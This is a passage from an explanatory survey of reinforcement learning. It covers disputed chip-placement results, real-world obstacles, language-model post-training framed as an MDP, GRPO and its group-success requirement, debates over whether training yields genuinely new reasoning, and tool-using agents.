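The results in chip design are less settled. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described an agent that places the blocks of a chip one at a time and is rewarded at the end for short wires and little congestion. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested the published method in 2023 and found that simulated annealing, a much older search technique, often did better. Goldie and Mirhoseini replied that the test had left out pretraining on other chips and used far less computing power. Google's own chip designs are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the original comparison.

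In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester list nine obstacles:

1. The agent may have to learn from fixed records of another controller.
2. Experience on the real system is limited.
3. States and actions can have many continuous dimensions.
4. The agent must rarely or never break safety limits.
5. The agent can't observe everything, and the system may change over time.
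6. The reward may be unclear, combine several goals or have to account for risk.
7. Operators want to understand the agent's decisions.
8. The agent must act at the speed of the system.
9. Sensors, controls and rewards can have long delays.

A good simulator gives the agent plenty of experience and lets it fail safely, which made the balloon and plasma controllers feasible. It doesn't help when the reward is unclear or when an operator wants the agent's decisions explained. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) still described practical use as limited, partly because performance falls sharply when even minor aspects of the environment change.

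### Text generation as an MDP

Companies train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In later training, often called post-training, it can generate its own answers and learn from rewards. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write this as an MDP:

- **State:** the prompt and the tokens written so far.
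- **Action:** the next token.
- **Transition:** add that token to the text.
- **Reward:** a checker's verdict on the finished text, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

In language-model training, the transitions are deterministic and known in advance. The learner can also return to any earlier point by copying the text up to there, the kind of reset SimGolf requires. But if only one answer earns a reward and the learner has no information about which one, the problem is as hard as the combination lock.

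A pretrained model has a very good idea where to look. It gives most of its probability to grammatical, relevant text, and many different texts contain the same correct answer. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 64 attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
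| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| One in a million | 0.006% |

The formula doesn't include the number of possible answers. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, about 693,000 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

### Why a group needs a success

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and 2 of 8 answers are right, each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 8 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

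One of the failed runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) earned a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps, because the model could never do the task. Clay and colleagues produced such failures deliberately by asking models for an exact film quotation, with a reward only for a complete match:

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
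| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Training Qwen3-8B on examples that included the quotation raised its starting rate to 42.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 100 per cent.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a reinforcement-learning run needs in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games. In one game, a key opens an ordinary chest on four tries in five, but one chest in twenty has a changed lock that only a second tool, such as a hammer, can open. The best choice is to switch tools after the key fails twice. They controlled how often a model tried this switch before reinforcement learning by changing how often the training games showed it.

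Of 210 runs, 53 learned the switch for all nine kinds of obstacle tested, 138 learned it for none, and 19 learned it for some. The best predictor of learning was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. A run had an even chance of learning when that number was about 35, and a 90 per cent chance when it was about 80.

This explains why large groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. A run of 102,400 attempts covers 25,600 problems in groups of 4, but only 400 in groups of 256. About 20 of those 400 have a changed lock, so no more than about 20 groups can contain a successful switch. Nine of ten runs learned with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. When the runs with groups of 256 went through the same 400 problems eight times, all ten learned.

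When the switch appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned it with the usual amount of training, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as much. The threshold of 35 groups is specific to this game and training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. But the experiment shows that a model may fail to discover a behavior simply because the training run was too short.

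### Is it reinforcement learning in name only?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that two assumptions make the text-generation MDP degenerate. The state is the list of actions taken so far, and the algorithm gives every token in an answer equal credit for the final reward. Together, these make the problem a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a context (here the question), makes one choice (the whole answer) and receives a reward.

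They also argue that GRPO amounts to a form of supervised learning. The model writes answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. To test this, they trained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 65.3 per cent to 92.1 with GRPO and to 91.5 with their supervised method. DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 82.4 per cent with GRPO and 83.7 with the supervised method.

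These scores are too close to show that either method is better on a test of about 1,000 problems. They are weaker evidence about hard problems, because the two methods weight answers differently when successes are rare. If one answer in 64 is right, GRPO gives it as much weight as the 63 wrong ones combined. The supervised method gives every answer equal weight, so the wrong answers outweigh the right one by 63 to 1.

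The equivalence can also be read as showing that a method that samples from the current policy and adjusts it according to rewards is learning by trial and error, whatever it is called. Clay and colleagues accept the bandit description and still call the process reinforcement learning, and the slot machines discussed earlier are a standard problem in the field. Any deterministic MDP with a fixed start can be described as one choice among complete action sequences. The combination lock can be described this way as a bandit with 2¹⁰⁰ options, but it still has 100 steps.

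The assumption about credit is the more serious of the two, and it comes from the algorithm, not the MDP. Another algorithm could estimate the value of a half-finished answer. *EVPO* (2026) found that a learned value function sometimes helps language-model training and sometimes hurts it. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that methods without a learned value function work unexpectedly well for language models, although evidence suggests that they are generally insufficient in standard reinforcement learning. The intermediate states therefore contain usable information, but current methods often work well without using it.

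The form of GRPO that Samineni and colleagues study divides an answer's credit or blame by its length. A penalty of 1 becomes 0.01 per token in a 100-token wrong answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so training favours longer wrong answers. In their experiments, wrong answers grew much longer while right ones grew only slightly. Longer answers after training are therefore, on their own, poor evidence of better reasoning.

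### Does training find solutions the base model could not?

Many researchers have tried to settle this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models did much better than their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models often caught up when allowed many attempts (recounted in Qu's *Primitives and Paths*, 2026). This suggests that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce.

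Training can even leave a model unable to solve problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and training raises one to 100 per cent and cuts the other to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but the average chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pass@k inversion and treats it as a failure of current training methods.

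Some gains don't require a correct reward. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its scores on mathematics tests rose. The same kind of training cut OLMo 3's score on GSM8K from 86 to about 32 per cent. They explain that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to write, which helps only if that is usually right. An improvement in one family of models is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned from the reward.

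The best evidence that training can go further comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which fixed rules turn letters into longer strings and back. The model then had to shrink a string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only if the final letter was right. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rules.

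The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, and found that the model first got better at the basic rules. Later it combined them into valid shortcuts, which it reused on other problems.

They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it only single steps. At four difficulty levels that required shortcuts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model had rarely solved such problems in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required on 7 of the 9 circuits where they tested it.

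This is hard to explain if training only made the base model's complete solutions more common. But failing 1,024 times doesn't prove that a solution has zero probability, and training makes far more attempts. Training also included easier problems, whose solutions could teach the model parts of the harder ones. The result resembles the lock that shows whether each dial is right, which lets a learner build on partial success. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a supervised model on successful attempts only, and it stopped improving earlier. This doesn't test Samineni and colleagues' equivalence, which also includes wrong answers.

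Qu tested how much a model must know before reinforcement learning. Three small models learned to rotate a five-digit string and to change its first digit, and could do each operation almost perfectly. They then had to combine the operations in sequences of two to four. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of such combinations before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Examples of combinations | One attempt: before → after | 64 attempts: before → after |
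|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 → 31.1% | 7.3 → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 → 86.8% | 53.3 → 97.1% |

Before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough, which may explain why it seems to be an exception. Knowing the separate skills wasn't enough for the two Qwen models, because they never produced a complete solution to reinforce. A few hundred examples made a large difference, and training then improved the success rate both on the first attempt and over 64 attempts.

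Rewards for partial progress can also help. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Rewarding only the final answer raised its success rate from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent, while rewarding each of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2 per cent. They take this as evidence that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, but the base model already succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 128 attempts. When they first trained the model to avoid the answer, so that its success rate was zero, neither reward restored its ability to solve the problem. The detailed reward also required someone to know the solution in advance.

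Studies of models' internals give a more conservative picture. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning and supervised training change a model's parameters in essentially the same way. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that training small models to play noughts and crosses rearranged the features they used without adding new information about concepts. Neither finding rules out that models learn new strategies, since a model can combine old features in a new way.

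The evidence so far indicates that reinforcement learning can make a language model solve problems it almost never solved before, if the model can reach those solutions through successes on easier problems or partial results. All the training experiments described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't measure how much reinforcement learning adds to the largest models.

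### Agents that use tools

When a language model browses the web or edits software, its next state can no longer be predicted from the tokens it chooses, because a web page, a program or a person also adds text. The complete history is still a formal state, as it is for any process, but the transitions are now random and unknown.

Agents also can't observe some of what matters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose call to a software library fails. A single error message often isn't enough to tell whether the agent made a typo, the test is unreliable, or a new version of the library changed how the function works.

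Their chest game is a small POMDP of this kind. A failed key may have jammed, which happens one time in five, or the lock may have changed. The agent starts with a 5 per cent belief that it has changed, and Bayes' rule gives the belief after each failure:

| Failures | Belief that the lock has changed | Chance the key works next | Chance the hammer works next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
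| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |

If only one attempt remains, the agent should use the key after one failure and the hammer after two. Before reinforcement learning, one set of models chose the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two, close to the beliefs. Afterwards the figures were 10 and 77 per cent, so the models made the better choice more often in both cases.

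No fixed sequence of actions is best here, because the right action depends on what the agent has just seen. Treating the task as a single choice therefore works much less well than it does for a mathematics answer. Rewards are also noisier. An agent can do the right thing and still fail because the key jammed, so comparing a few attempts is a less reliable way to tell which actions were good.

Episodes can also be much longer. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation over many turns could easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in earlier successes on games such as Go. Developers can preserve some of the convenient structure by running agents in software whose state they can save and restore, but they can't roll back a sent email or a completed purchase this way.

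Failed attempts can still be informative, because they contain error messages and test results as well as a reward of zero. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) used this information on two programming tasks that a four-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times out of 64. GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. The model instead reviewed its failures and trained on the reviews, and after 40 updates it solved the tasks 1.75 and 3.29 per cent of the time. These gains are small and may not be real, since a model that succeeds 1.75 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing 64 times in a row. But even a success rate that low is enough for group-based training to begin.
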